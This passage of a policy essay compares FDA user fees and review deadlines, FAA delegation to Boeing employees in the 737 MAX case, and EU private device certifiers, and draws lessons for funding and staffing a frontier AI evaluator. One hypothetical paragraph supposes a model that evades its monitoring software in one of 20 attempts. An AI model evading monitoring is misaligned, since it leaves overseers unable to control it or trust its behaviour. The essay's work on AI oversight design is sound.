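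Staff growth, as well as the deadlines, helped make reviews faster. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, partly because of the fees. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues, 2003) studied several decades of reviews and found that the number of staff was the main influence on review times, regardless of who funded the staff. If this is right, Congress could have achieved much of the improvement with an ordinary appropriation.

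### Negotiating with the companies

Before each renewal, the FDA and the industry negotiate the deadlines and the agency's other promises, and write them into a "commitment letter". Congress then votes on the fees. It has generally accepted the negotiated terms unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service.

For the current round, the FDA's *PDUFA VIII* lists 57 meetings with industry between early November 2025 and early January 2026, and three with patient groups and other outsiders. Many of the industry meetings were for small working groups, so the totals exaggerate the difference, but only industry was negotiating with the agency. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2026), the minutes of the final session on 15 May, lists eight FDA officials and 14 industry representatives, including employees of Pfizer, Eli Lilly, Amgen and Vertex, but nobody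 from a patient or consumer group.

Those groups could comment at their own meetings. At one in April, several participants were concerned that the emphasis on speed could overshadow safety and that the agreement didn't measure whether the fees were producing safer drugs, according to FDA minutes (2026). They also objected that independent researchers couldn't attend the meetings where the FDA and companies discuss the agency's system for monitoring drugs on the market. At the groups' last meeting, FDA staff told them the negotiations had already closed.

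The expiry date gives the companies more influence, because the agency could lose three-quarters of its review money on one day. In 2022 Senate Democrats added measures to the renewal, including one to let people import prescription drugs, and the bipartisan deal broke down. Congress passed a version without most of these additions on the day the old law expired. The FDA had held off on layoff notices partly because its saved fees would last until early November, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers strike deal on ‘practically clean’ FDA user fee bill* (2022). At the end of fiscal 2025 its available savings would have lasted about 11 and a half weeks.

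The current law expires on 30 September 2027. The FDA published the proposed terms for the next five years in August 2026, took comments until 16 October and has to send Congress the final version by 15 January 2027, according to Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026). The proposal would cut the base revenue by $48.3 million and reserve money to bring staffing back to its 2025 level. Outside experts would also study why the agency rejects some applications in the first round of review. An FDA official doesn't expect the Democratic victory in the midterm elections to affect the renewal, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*. But *As PDUFA VIII talks begin, FDA wants ‘America First’ on the table* (2025), in the trade publication BioCentury, predicted that the White House or Congress would be tempted to use the bill as a bargaining chip.

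The government has its own aims in these talks. Under the proposal, a company would pay half the application fee if it had run at least one early-stage trial in the United States, and only American companies would qualify for the small-business waiver. Another change matters more for safety. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), the FDA could extend the deadline once, by three months, while a company responds to problems found in a factory inspection.

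### Safety problems in drugs approved near the deadline

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, compared drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The odds that a company later withdrew a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high in the pre-deadline group. The odds of a later black-box warning, the most serious warning the FDA puts on a label, were 4.4 times as high.

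Few drugs are withdrawn, so the first estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 1.3 to 27.8. If two in 100 drugs approved at other times were later withdrawn, the estimate would imply about ten in 100 for drugs approved just before the deadline, but the interval would allow for fewer than three or as many as 36.

FDA officials replied in the same journal that Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn had misclassified some drugs and that the corrected data did not support their conclusion. The researchers published corrected figures and stood by their main finding. The dispute is a reason to distrust the exact size of the original ratios, since reclassifying a few drugs can change them a lot.

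In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and three other colleagues again found more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts among drugs approved just before the deadline. They also studied the FDA's advisory committees, the outside experts who discuss difficult applications in public, and suggested that deadlines interfere with the last stage of deliberation. Reviewers decide at that stage what the label will tell doctors about a drug's risks, so rushing it could do harm even after a careful scientific review.

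A separate team, Downing, Shah and colleagues, got a smaller but more precise result in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2017). They followed 222 drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 and counted withdrawals, new black-box warnings and other safety announcements. Drugs approved near the deadline had 1.9 times as many of these events as other drugs (confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). Drugs the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many as those with longer reviews.

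The low rate among the fastest reviews shows that speed alone doesn't explain the problem. Reviewers can probably recognise some drugs as straightforward and approve them early. The drugs still under review near the deadline would then be the more difficult ones, and might have had more safety problems however long the FDA took.

### Whether hard cases drift to the deadline

If this drift were the whole explanation, drugs approved after the deadline should have even more problems, because they were presumably the hardest cases. But the 2007 study found that drugs approved just before the deadline had a substantially different record from both very early and late approvals. This difference is the best evidence in these studies that the deadline itself does harm.

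This evidence isn't conclusive, because the FDA has often already refused a late drug in a complete response letter, and the company has come back with new data or a safer label. The late drugs may have fewer problems because the agency was willing to refuse them the first time, and not simply because it spent a few more weeks on the same review.

Drift and haste also have different effects on the total number of safety problems. Suppose 20 of every 100 drugs approved after unhurried review would turn out to have a serious problem. If the deadline only changes when the FDA approves the difficult drugs, more of those 20 will be approved just before the deadline, but there will still be 20. If the deadline makes reviewers miss problems, the number will rise.

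*Era of Faster FDA Drug Approval Has Also Seen Increased Black-Box Warnings and Market Withdrawals* (Frank, Himmelstein and colleagues, 2014) tracked 748 drugs that the FDA approved between 1975 and 2009. Over up to 16 years of follow-up, 26.7 of every 100 drugs approved after the Prescription Drug User Fee Act received a new black-box warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 21.2 of every 100 approved before it, a difference of roughly one drug in 18.

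This result fits the view that deadlines cause mistakes, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of deadlines from that of other changes. Between the 1970s and the 2000s, the kinds of drugs companies developed changed, and the FDA got better at finding side effects. The agency also came under pressure to warn doctors sooner after the painkiller Vioxx turned out to raise the risk of heart attacks.

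Earlier approval would have increased the number of warnings even if reviewers had been just as careful. Before 1992, most new medicines reached patients abroad first, so doctors there could discover a side effect before the FDA decided. According to the Chamber, about 70 percent of new medicines are now approved first in the United States. American patients get these drugs sooner, but they are also the first exposed to any dangers the trials missed.

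Together, the studies make it likely that deadlines caused some harm, though nobody has a reliable estimate of how much. The best test would be to give randomly chosen applications a longer limit and compare their safety problems with those of the other applications. The FDA has never done this. Its new power to extend some deadlines by three months won't amount to such a test, because the agency would choose drugs with known factory problems rather than choosing at random.

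### What patients gained

Faster approval also saves lives when the drug is good. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that the Act had produced $14 billion to $31 billion in benefits, which they converted to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. To estimate the harm, they looked at drugs that companies submitted in the Act's first decade and later withdrew for safety reasons, and calculated that these had caused the loss of at most 56,000 years of life.

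The estimate of the gain comes from converting the whole economic benefit, including $7 billion to $11 billion for the drug companies, into years of life at $100,000 each. Patients and other consumers gained $7 billion to $20 billion, or 70,000 to 200,000 years of life at the same rate. That is still more than Philipson and colleagues' highest estimate of the harm from withdrawn drugs, though the harm estimate leaves out drugs that stayed on the market with new warnings.

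Philipson and colleagues compared the Act with no Act, so their comparison doesn't show that the deadlines were worth having in their present form. Most of the gain could have come from the additional reviewers, and Congress might have kept nearly all of it with the same number of staff and more flexible deadlines.

### Money, deadlines and a seat at the table

Critics of the Act often object that the industry pays its own regulator. The fees, the deadlines and the industry's part in the negotiations all began in 1992, so researchers can't separate their effects by comparing drugs from before and after that year.

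Comparisons between drugs approved under the Act can separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of industry money. The FDA was working under the same fee system whether it approved a drug in the ninth month or a year later, so the deadline can explain why drugs approved just before it did worse, while dependence on industry money can't by itself. This is much stronger evidence against the deadlines than against the money, but it doesn't prove the money harmless. If fees made reviewers a little more lenient towards every drug, these comparisons wouldn't show it.

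No study has measured the effect of the industry's seat in the negotiations, and doing so would be hard because the industry has taken part in every round. The case against the seat is based on the resulting agreement, which contains the deadlines implicated in the safety problems. It also includes detailed measures of the FDA's speed, but none of whether patients end up with safer drugs. Companies know things that the FDA needs to hear, such as how factory problems delay approvals, but they can explain these in a public hearing without bargaining over how long a safety review may take.

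Drug companies get their influence over the FDA from acting together each time user fees come up for renewal, when the agency needs a deal before its money runs out. They can't take their fees to another regulator, as thrifts could.

### If AI developers offered the same deal

Frontier AI developers could afford the FDA's fees. An evaluator that charged $4.6 million for each of 20 releases a year would raise $92 million, slightly more than IFP thinks CAISI needs to do everything the government has assigned to it. But a fee for each release would encourage developers to combine several models into one submission, and the evaluator's income would fall in years with few releases. An annual charge, which provides most of the FDA's fee income, would avoid both problems.

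Promising a fixed review time is much more dangerous for an AI evaluator than for the FDA. A drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, so the company has a strong reason to answer questions quickly and supply whatever is missing. If a voluntary AI test runs late, the developer can release the model anyway. It may even gain by answering slowly, because the evaluator then has less time to find a fault. The EU's AI Office can order a model off the market, but only if it shows a serious risk, whereas a drug company has to show that its product is safe before selling it.

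The FDA also starts each review with far better evidence than AI evaluators have. Drug companies spend years on trials, often after discussing with the agency which patients to include and what to measure, and the reviewers then have months to check the results. AI evaluators have no comparable data, so they have to produce much of the evidence themselves during the review, and they can produce less of it in a shorter review.

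Suppose an evaluator with 16 testers promises to finish 90 percent of its reviews within two weeks. With 20 releases a year, it can miss the deadline only twice. In the earlier staffing example, a full review occupies all 16 testers for two weeks, so if three models arrive together, two reviews will be late and the year's allowance will be used up. If several models arrive together again that year, the evaluator will have to break its promise or skip some tests, and outsiders would notice a missed deadline more easily than a skipped test.

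An evaluator could accept the money and refuse the promise. If developers insist on some limit, the clock should start only when the evaluator has working access to the model and all the documents it has asked for, and should stop whenever it is waiting for the developer. The evaluator should be able to extend the review when it finds a serious fault, as the FDA may soon be able to do for factory problems. (How long AI reviews should last depends on the kind of access the evaluator has.)

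If time still runs out, the evaluator should publish a list of the tests it didn't finish and not call the review complete. This lets it meet the deadline honestly, much as a complete response letter does for the FDA, although the list, unlike the letter, won't stop the release.

The evaluator could also make better use of a short review by discussing tests with developers early, as the FDA does with drug trials. It could specify some tests for developers to run during training and require them to keep the full records. Its staff could then spend the review repeating a sample of those tests and running their own secret ones.

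The legislature should set any time limits itself, after a public hearing, and make the power to charge developers permanent so that the evaluator doesn't need their support every few years to pay its staff. The evaluator should count the serious faults that others find after each review, and check whether reviews that ended just before a deadline missed more than the rest. With only 20 models a year, it would take many years to detect even a doubling of the fault rate, so the evaluator should also investigate each missed fault and ask whether more time would have revealed it.

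## What to delegate, and what happened when aircraft makers' staff acted for the regulator

An evaluator delegates when it accepts outsiders' checks in place of its own, as when it designs a test, lets the developer run it and repeats only a sample. Small regulators delegate because they would otherwise leave much of the work undone. They can delegate to outside firms or, at the extreme, to employees of the company under review. The American aviation regulator has relied on aircraft makers' employees for more than 50 years. Flying became extremely safe in that time, but in 2018 and 2019 two planes of a model approved this way crashed, killing 346 people.

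### A rule for dividing the work

Stein and colleagues used the nine regimes they studied to derive a rule for dividing up audits. They split an audit into developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it, because different people can do each part. For instance, in a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, government scientists could write the questions and judge the answers, while the developer's engineers could run the test.

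The regulator chooses the kind of auditor for each part by considering first how critical the work is, then who could do it most efficiently. Work is more critical when a failure could badly harm outsiders, the risk is poorly understood, the evidence is sensitive or a company's claims are expensive to verify. Critical work needs an independent auditor, either the public body itself or someone it appoints. For less critical work, efficiency matters more, so the regulator looks for whoever already has the staff, skills and access, or could acquire them most easily. Stein and colleagues would let a company choose its own auditor only where the risks are well understood and the test follows a standard procedure.

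For frontier AI, the rule gives roughly this division:

| Work | Who should do it |
|---|---|
| Attacks on safeguards and searches for dangerous abilities, using special tools or access to the model's internals | The public body, with specialists it appoints |
| Standard question sets that anyone can run through the model's ordinary interface | Private auditors under public oversight |
| Reviews of risk management and record-keeping | Private auditors under public oversight |
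| Reviews of computer and building security | Mostly private auditors, but public ones where the evidence is sensitive |

The division of work can change over time. According to Stein and colleagues, regulators in aviation and medicine learned from years of access to companies' information, wrote clearer standards and gradually passed work to private auditors. If an AI evaluator delegated most of its testing from the start, its staff would miss the years of experience that teach them to recognise a bad test.

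The rule is a sensible starting point, but it comes from how existing regimes divide the work. Stein and colleagues assumed that a regime works if its auditors suit the industry's risks, and did not measure how well the existing regimes perform.

They class aviation as an industry where public bodies are heavily involved in all three parts of an audit. But a regulator can formally keep the critical work and still delegate most of it. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification work on their own aircraft, according to government figures in the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

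### Employees who sign for the regulator

No company may sell a new aircraft model in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that the design meets its safety rules. The law lets the FAA hand much of the checking to qualified private individuals. At Boeing these delegates are engineers and other specialists who decide, on the FAA's behalf, whether part of a design complies. Boeing pays and supervises them, and can dismiss them. The FAA can withdraw a delegate's authority but seldom does, and in one case doing so took more than three years.

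The FAA used to appoint each delegate individually, and delegates dealt regularly with an FAA official who oversaw their work. They were either company employees or independent consultants. In 2005 the FAA created Organization Designation Authorization, which it had fully introduced by 2009. Under this system it authorises a whole company, and an experienced company like Boeing could then choose and manage its own delegates with little FAA involvement.

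The change saved the FAA time, partly because delegates sent fewer questions to its specialists. Boeing's managers and advisers now decided how to pass information between the two groups. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that delegates under the old one knew they would lose their livelihoods if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and he thought the new system lacked that check.

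Boeing had about 1,500 delegates. The FAA office that supervised them had 42 to 45 staff, including 23 or 24 engineers, of whom only six were senior. That is about 35 delegates for each staff member and more than 60 for each engineer. The engineers also had to do the certification work that the FAA had not delegated. If 24 engineers each spent half of an 1,800-hour year on supervision, each delegate would get about 14 hours a year.

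In 2015 the inspector general of the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, found that the agency had no good way to work out how many supervisors it needed. FAA staff often reported paperwork errors instead of problems that could bring down a plane. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the 737 MAX, unions representing the agency's engineers warned that the Boeing office concentrated on meeting the company's certification needs and put few resources into oversight.

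### How the 737 MAX software got through

The MAX was a new version of a plane that the FAA had first certified in 1967. Its larger engines made it less stable in some situations, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the plane's two sensors that measured the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane dived into the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way on 10 March 2019.

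The FAA meant to delegate only well-understood or low-risk designs and to review new and safety-critical ones itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, about a third. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87 percent. It initially kept the safety documents on MCAS but later delegated those too.

Boeing had also made MCAS look less new than it was. In June 2013 its staff worried that calling the software a new function might mean more certification work and pilot training. They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, and a delegate approved the decision. According to the record of that decision, the name MCAS would still be used internally, though a Boeing lawyer told the House Transportation Committee in 2020 that the team had merely agreed to keep the name.

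In March 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS to give it more control over the plane, but did not update its certification plans or tell the FAA office that supervised the delegates. The office found out only after the Lion Air crash.

Several delegates knew about other warning signs. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and had judged the result catastrophic. In 2016 a delegate asked whether repeated activation could make the plane hard to control. Boeing made minor adjustments, but the delegate's colleagues decided the plane broke no real requirement. Neither the test result nor the delegate's concern reached the FAA, because no rule required delegates to report them.

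The FAA also failed to use what it knew. Its test pilots learned of the redesign because it affected flights they took part in, but they didn't tell other FAA offices. The FAA group responsible for pilot training agreed to Boeing's request to remove MCAS from the flight manual without knowing that the software had become more powerful. No central office followed the whole certification. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded that if FAA specialists had known the details, they would probably have seen that MCAS could overpower the other controls.

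Most of this account comes from the committee's Democratic staff, who were investigating a Republican administration's agency. But they worked from an estimated 600,000 pages of records, and the Department of Transportation's inspector general reached similar conclusions in a 2021 audit. The inspector general found that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. He also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, so the system could fail without anyone breaking the rules of delegation.

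The committee did not investigate delegation at other manufacturers. The international panel did not study them exhaustively, but it noticed that the FAA, which had let Boeing approve its own certification plans, didn't seem to let many others do the same. The MAX case is therefore strong evidence against delegating as much as the FAA did to Boeing, and weaker evidence against using company employees at all.

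Boeing's 787 had a similar problem earlier. A former FAA engineer testified that a colleague had proposed enclosing the plane's lithium batteries in a steel container in case they caught fire. FAA managers left the decision to Boeing's delegates, who approved the batteries without one. After batteries on two planes overheated in January 2013, the FAA grounded the model and then required a steel container.

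### Pressure on the delegates

Boeing surveyed its delegates in November 2016, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. More than 520 took part, and 39 percent of them perceived potential "undue pressure". Most of that group had encountered it more than once. Some 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

About a third of the delegates answered the survey, and the unhappy ones may have been more eager to answer than the rest, or more afraid to. But even if none of the others felt any pressure, the roughly 200 who said they did would be about one in seven of all Boeing's delegates. The survey measured perceptions, so it doesn't show how often delegates approved something unsafe. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, stressed to Congress that 97 percent of those surveyed understood how to report pressure, but that is not very reassuring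 if so many were afraid to report it.

The FAA already knew about the conflict of interest. In a 2015 settlement over other safety violations, it had required the two most senior people in Boeing's delegate programme to stop advocating for the company. In June 2019 and March 2020, after the crashes, it sent Boeing letters of investigation about possible pressure on delegates, according to Claims Journal (2020).

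The regulator's staff also reported pressure. In a survey of the FAA's safety staff, 56 percent of respondents in the aircraft certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions, though only a quarter of the safety staff replied. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots react while the agency was testing whether the MAX could fly again. A public body that takes a test back from a company still has to prevent the company from influencing it.

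### The 2020 reform and the door plug

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each delegate at the large manufacturers and provide officials to advise the delegates, who can speak to the agency directly. Managers who interfere with a delegate's work face fines. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command, as MCAS did. The FAA also cannot delegate certain safety-critical work until it has checked the company's assumptions about how pilots will react.

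The Act restored much of the older link between delegates and the regulator, but Boeing still pays and manages the delegates. In February 2024 an expert panel created under the Act reported that Boeing had reorganised how it managed delegates, making retaliation less likely. Managers could still punish a delegate through pay or by ranking them lower when the company cut jobs.

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Boeing's workers had opened the plug at the factory for a repair and had not put back the four bolts that held it in place.

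In 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and supervision of its factory workers. It also found that the FAA's inspections had failed to make Boeing fix repeated problems with recording the removal of parts.

The plug's design was sound, unlike that of MCAS, and the accident came from a mistake on the factory floor. In 2019 the FAA had taken back from Boeing the job of issuing each finished MAX's safety certificate, but its inspectors couldn't easily see missing bolts behind a cabin wall, and Boeing had no record that anyone had opened the plug. An AI evaluator that tests only the finished model could likewise miss a mistake made during training, so taking the final check away from the company won't be enough.

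Gulf News reported that Boeing's workers still felt pressure to meet schedules in a survey taken four months after the accident. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining the company $3.1 million for hundreds of quality violations around the time of the accident. It alleged that an employee had pressed a delegate to approve a MAX in time for delivery, although the delegate had found that the plane didn't meet the standards. If that is true, the pressure continued after the reform, but this time the regulator found out.

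The FAA has nevertheless kept the system. In 2025 it renewed Boeing's authority for three years. That September it began letting the company's delegates issue safety certificates for some MAX and 787 planes again, in alternate weeks with FAA inspectors, which lets the FAA compare the planes each group approves. The Department of Transportation's inspector general still lists two of the 14 recommendations from its 2021 audit as open. One is to update the rule on adding new technology to old aircraft models, which was central to the MAX case.

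### The case for delegation

Defenders of delegation can cite one of the best safety records in any industry. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines had one passenger death in about 90 million flights. Over the 20 years to 2018, deaths per 100 million passengers fell by 95 percent. Aviation regulators around the world use delegates because a manufacturer's engineers know its planes better than any official could. The FAA would have had to add 750 people to an office with about 24 engineers to replace even half of Boeing's delegates.

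This record makes it hard to argue that company employees can never act for a regulator. But it covers only American airlines, so it leaves out the deaths in the two MAX crashes, which involved foreign airlines. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also deserve much of the credit. Many of the planes in service got their FAA certification before 2009, when the agency still appointed delegates individually, so the record is better evidence for that system than for the one that approved the MAX.

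### Relying on developers' own evaluations

AI developers also test their own models, and customers, journalists and legislators often rely on the results. The EU AI Act and the American state laws depend on this testing too. But no government appointed the employees who run the tests, and none can remove them. Unlike Boeing's delegates, these employees don't sign on the public's behalf.

| | Aircraft delegate before 2009 | Boeing delegate, 2009–2021 | Boeing delegate since 2022 | AI developer's tester |
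|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by | FAA | Boeing | Boeing, with FAA approval | Developer |
| Paid by | Employer or clients | Boeing | Boeing | Developer |
| Contact with the regulator | Regular and direct | Mostly through Boeing managers | Direct contact allowed | None required |
| Can the regulator remove them? | Yes | Yes, but it rarely did | Yes | No |

California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers and prohibits large developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risks. But an employee can still stay silent, and a company can mislead people without saying anything false. For example, keeping the 10-second simulator result from the FAA didn't require a false statement.

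Suppose a developer's tester finds that a model evades its monitoring software in one of every 20 attempts. Colleagues reply that this is below the limit in the company's safety framework, and the company correctly reports that the model is within its limits. An evaluator who had seen the result might have asked what happens when a million copies of the model are running. The colleagues' reply is much like the one Boeing's delegate received about repeated activation, except that the FAA had at least written the requirements in that case, while under SB 53 the developer writes its own framework.

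*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says the public is right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given what has happened in other industries. Published information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. Most outside assessments don't solve this, because they rely on public information and products. When developers share more, they usually set the terms in private contracts and can influence what outsiders test, when, and what they publish.

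Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to make this dependence visible. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception, but nobody yet knows how to do that for a frontier developer. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain from demand for audits. An evaluator could still use the four levels to tell readers how much of a finding depends on the company's own claims.

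An evaluator that ignored developers' own tests would miss much of the best evidence available. Developers' staff know how a model works and can examine it during training, long before any outsider sees it. They also sometimes publish embarrassing results, as Anthropic did with its cybersecurity incidents. But an evaluator can't tell from published results what a company has left out.

### When insiders can do the work

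No study has compared delegates' decisions under different rules, so most of the evidence comes from the contrast between the older aviation system and Boeing's. This evidence suggests that company employees can act for a regulator if their tasks are narrow, the standards are clear, and the regulator chooses the employees, talks to them directly and can remove them.

AI has few written standards like those aviation built up over decades, so an evaluator can safely delegate less. A developer's staff could run a fixed set of questions and hand over the full records. They should not decide whether a new kind of safeguard is good enough, which is the sort of judgement the FAA should have kept for itself with MCAS.

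The evaluator should appoint individual employees of the developer as delegates and be able to end an appointment within days. The developer should need the evaluator's consent to dismiss a delegate or cut their pay, and no delegate's bonus should depend on a release date. These protections go further than the 2020 Act, which left Boeing's managers some power over its delegates' careers.

Delegates should also have to report more than rule violations. At Boeing, nobody was required to tell the regulator the most important facts. An AI delegate should have to report any result that contradicts an assumption in the company's safety case, and any later change to the model or its safeguards. If the change is large, the evaluator should take the task back until its own staff have examined the new version. This will happen often, because developers change their models far more quickly than Boeing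 changes a plane.

An evaluator should appoint only as many delegates as it can supervise. If ten of its staff each spend 200 working days a year supervising delegates, and each delegate needs ten days of supervision a year, the evaluator can supervise 200 delegates, or 40 at each of five developers. In the earlier calculation, Boeing's delegates got about two days each. No study has established that ten days is enough, so an evaluator should start with fewer than 200 delegates and add more only if its checks find little wrong.

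Each model should also have one official who follows it through the whole review and sees everything that delegates and colleagues learn about it. This is easier in a body of 100 people than it was at the FAA, where the test pilots who knew about the redesign worked in a different office from the people who needed to know.

If a developer won't accept such conditions, the evaluator can still read the developer's test results, but it should treat them as the company's claims and label them that way in anything it publishes.

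## Using accredited outside certifiers

An evaluator that doesn't trust a developer's employees to check their own company can use outside firms instead. The state sets requirements for a product, and an accreditor, usually a public authority, approves private certifiers to check products against them. The manufacturer chooses and pays one of these certifiers, and can sell the product once the certifier issues a certificate. The public body mostly watches the certifiers, so it can oversee a large market with a small staff.

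The European Union has regulated medical devices this way since the 1990s. For higher-risk products, such as pacemakers and breast implants, a manufacturer needs a certificate from a "notified body", the EU's name for a certifier. National authorities appoint these bodies, but a certificate from any of them lets the manufacturer sell the product across the whole European market. In the United States, the FDA reviews most such devices itself.

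Certifiers suit some products better than others. Stein and colleagues describe how, in American telecommunications, private auditors collect and judge the evidence on radio devices, while the public body judges only the auditors. A transmitter either stays within its permitted frequencies or doesn't, and another laboratory can repeat the measurement. Judging whether the clinical evidence for a new implant is good enough is much harder, and two honest certifiers may disagree, so a manufacturer has more to gain from choosing a certifier likely to approve its product.

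### How competition rewards leniency

A clinical study can cost millions of euros. In 2012 a European device certificate cost between €2,750 and €50,000, according to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012). A certifier that didn't insist on a study could save a manufacturer far more than the price of the certificate.

One lenient firm can undo the work of many strict ones. Suppose 69 certifiers each catch 90 percent of faulty devices and a 70th catches 20 percent. If manufacturers chose certifiers at random, 89 percent of faulty devices would be caught. If every manufacturer with a faulty device chose the lenient firm, the share would fall to 20 percent.

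The best large-scale evidence of this effect comes from car emissions tests. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 private garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. The finding is a correlation, but we would expect garages to lose those customers if drivers shop for a pass.

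Device certifiers seem to have felt the same pressure. In 2012 undercover reporters from the BMJ, a medical journal, and The Daily Telegraph invented a metal hip replacement modelled on one that its maker had recalled worldwide. Their file stated that the hip released potentially toxic levels of metal into the body. They took the file to 14 certifiers in five countries and asked for quotations for certifying the hip. The certifiers competed on price, speed and likelihood of success, and only a few said they would insist on a clinical study. An official at a Czech certifier said it was on the side of manufacturers, not patients. A Hungarian certifier said its clients rarely failed, if ever.

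Certifiers in Slovakia and the Czech Republic provisionally approved the hip, and one varied its fee depending on whether the device passed, according to Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation*. Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business* reports that another certifier, SGS, responded that its full technical review would have caught the fault. That may be true, since the reporters didn't take the hip through a complete review. The investigation is good evidence of how certifiers won customers but weaker evidence of how many bad devices they approved.

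### What TÜV Rheinland checked at PIP

In March 2010 French health inspectors visited the breast implant manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) and found that it had filled many of its implants with a silicone gel other than the one in its approved design. Up to 400,000 women worldwide had received PIP's implants, according to the European Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions* (2014). The implants ruptured unusually often, although an EU scientific committee found no convincing medical reason to remove intact ones.

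The certifier was TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company. It had approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and the design of the implants in 2004. Its auditors read the design file, examined PIP's procedures, and checked the purchasing department during visits between November 2004 and February 2009. They always announced their visits and didn't test the implants. European law allowed certifiers to make surprise visits, but the Commission found that none had ever done so.

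The purchasing records contained enough evidence to expose the fraud. According to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, investigators found that PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004, yet made about 20,000 implants that year, as many as in the previous three years together. PIP had deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its computer system but had not falsified the figures for the approved gel. An auditor who compared gel bought with implants made would have seen the gap, and one question to the supplier would have confirmed it. A surprise visit would also have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming.

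TÜV Rheinland replies in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that PIP deceived it with a sophisticated fraud, and that its job was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test the finished implants. The criminal courts agreed that TÜV Rheinland was a victim. The company also argued in court that matching purchases to production was complicated, and that a certifier had to do it only if there were signs of trouble.

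The EU's Court of Justice partly supported this argument in 2017. It held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once evidence suggested that a device might not meet the rules. The French high court applied that ruling in 2018 and held that TÜV should have investigated further, since its own subcontractor claimed to have checked the raw material records (Jones Day, *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies*, 2019).

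In 2021 an appeal court awarded 13,456 women a provisional €3,000 each for their anxiety, according to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). That is about €40 million, roughly 800 times the highest price the undercover reporters were quoted for a certificate. But the same court had cleared TÜV in 2015. In 2023, 13 years after the fraud was discovered, the high court upheld the finding of fault. It sent the damages back for another court to reconsider because the appeal judges had held TÜV responsible from 2001 for a discrepancy it could first have noticed in 2004.

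None of these rulings found that TÜV went easy on PIP to keep its business. The standard was also clear, since the implants had to contain the approved gel. TÜV failed because it relied on the documents PIP showed it and didn't check them against anything PIP hadn't prepared for the audit, so ending competition between certifiers would not have fixed the problem.

### Whether European devices were less safe

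The broadest comparison is *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016), which tracked 309 new heart, bone and nerve devices that the EU approved between 2005 and 2010. Of the 232 that the EU approved first, 27 percent later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14 percent of the 77 that the United States approved first. After the researchers adjusted for time, type of device, approval route and company size, the rate for the EU-first devices was 2.9 times as high, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.4 to 6.2.

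The cause may be the legal standard rather than the use of private certifiers. American law required evidence that a high-risk device was effective, while European law mainly required that it be safe and perform as its manufacturer intended. A public agency applying the European standard might have approved many of the same devices.

Companies may also have taken their riskiest inventions to Europe first. TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* reports that devices needing a full new application in the United States were approved there a median of 36 months after Europe, while devices that could use the easier American route were approved only one month later. Hwang and colleagues adjusted for the approval route, but two devices on the same route can still differ greatly in risk.

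Of the 232 EU-first devices, 103 had no American approval. Some of their makers may have given up on the United States after problems appeared in Europe, which would raise the count of alerts in the EU-first group. But if the FDA kept such devices out, removing them from the comparison would hide part of the benefit of a stricter regulator.

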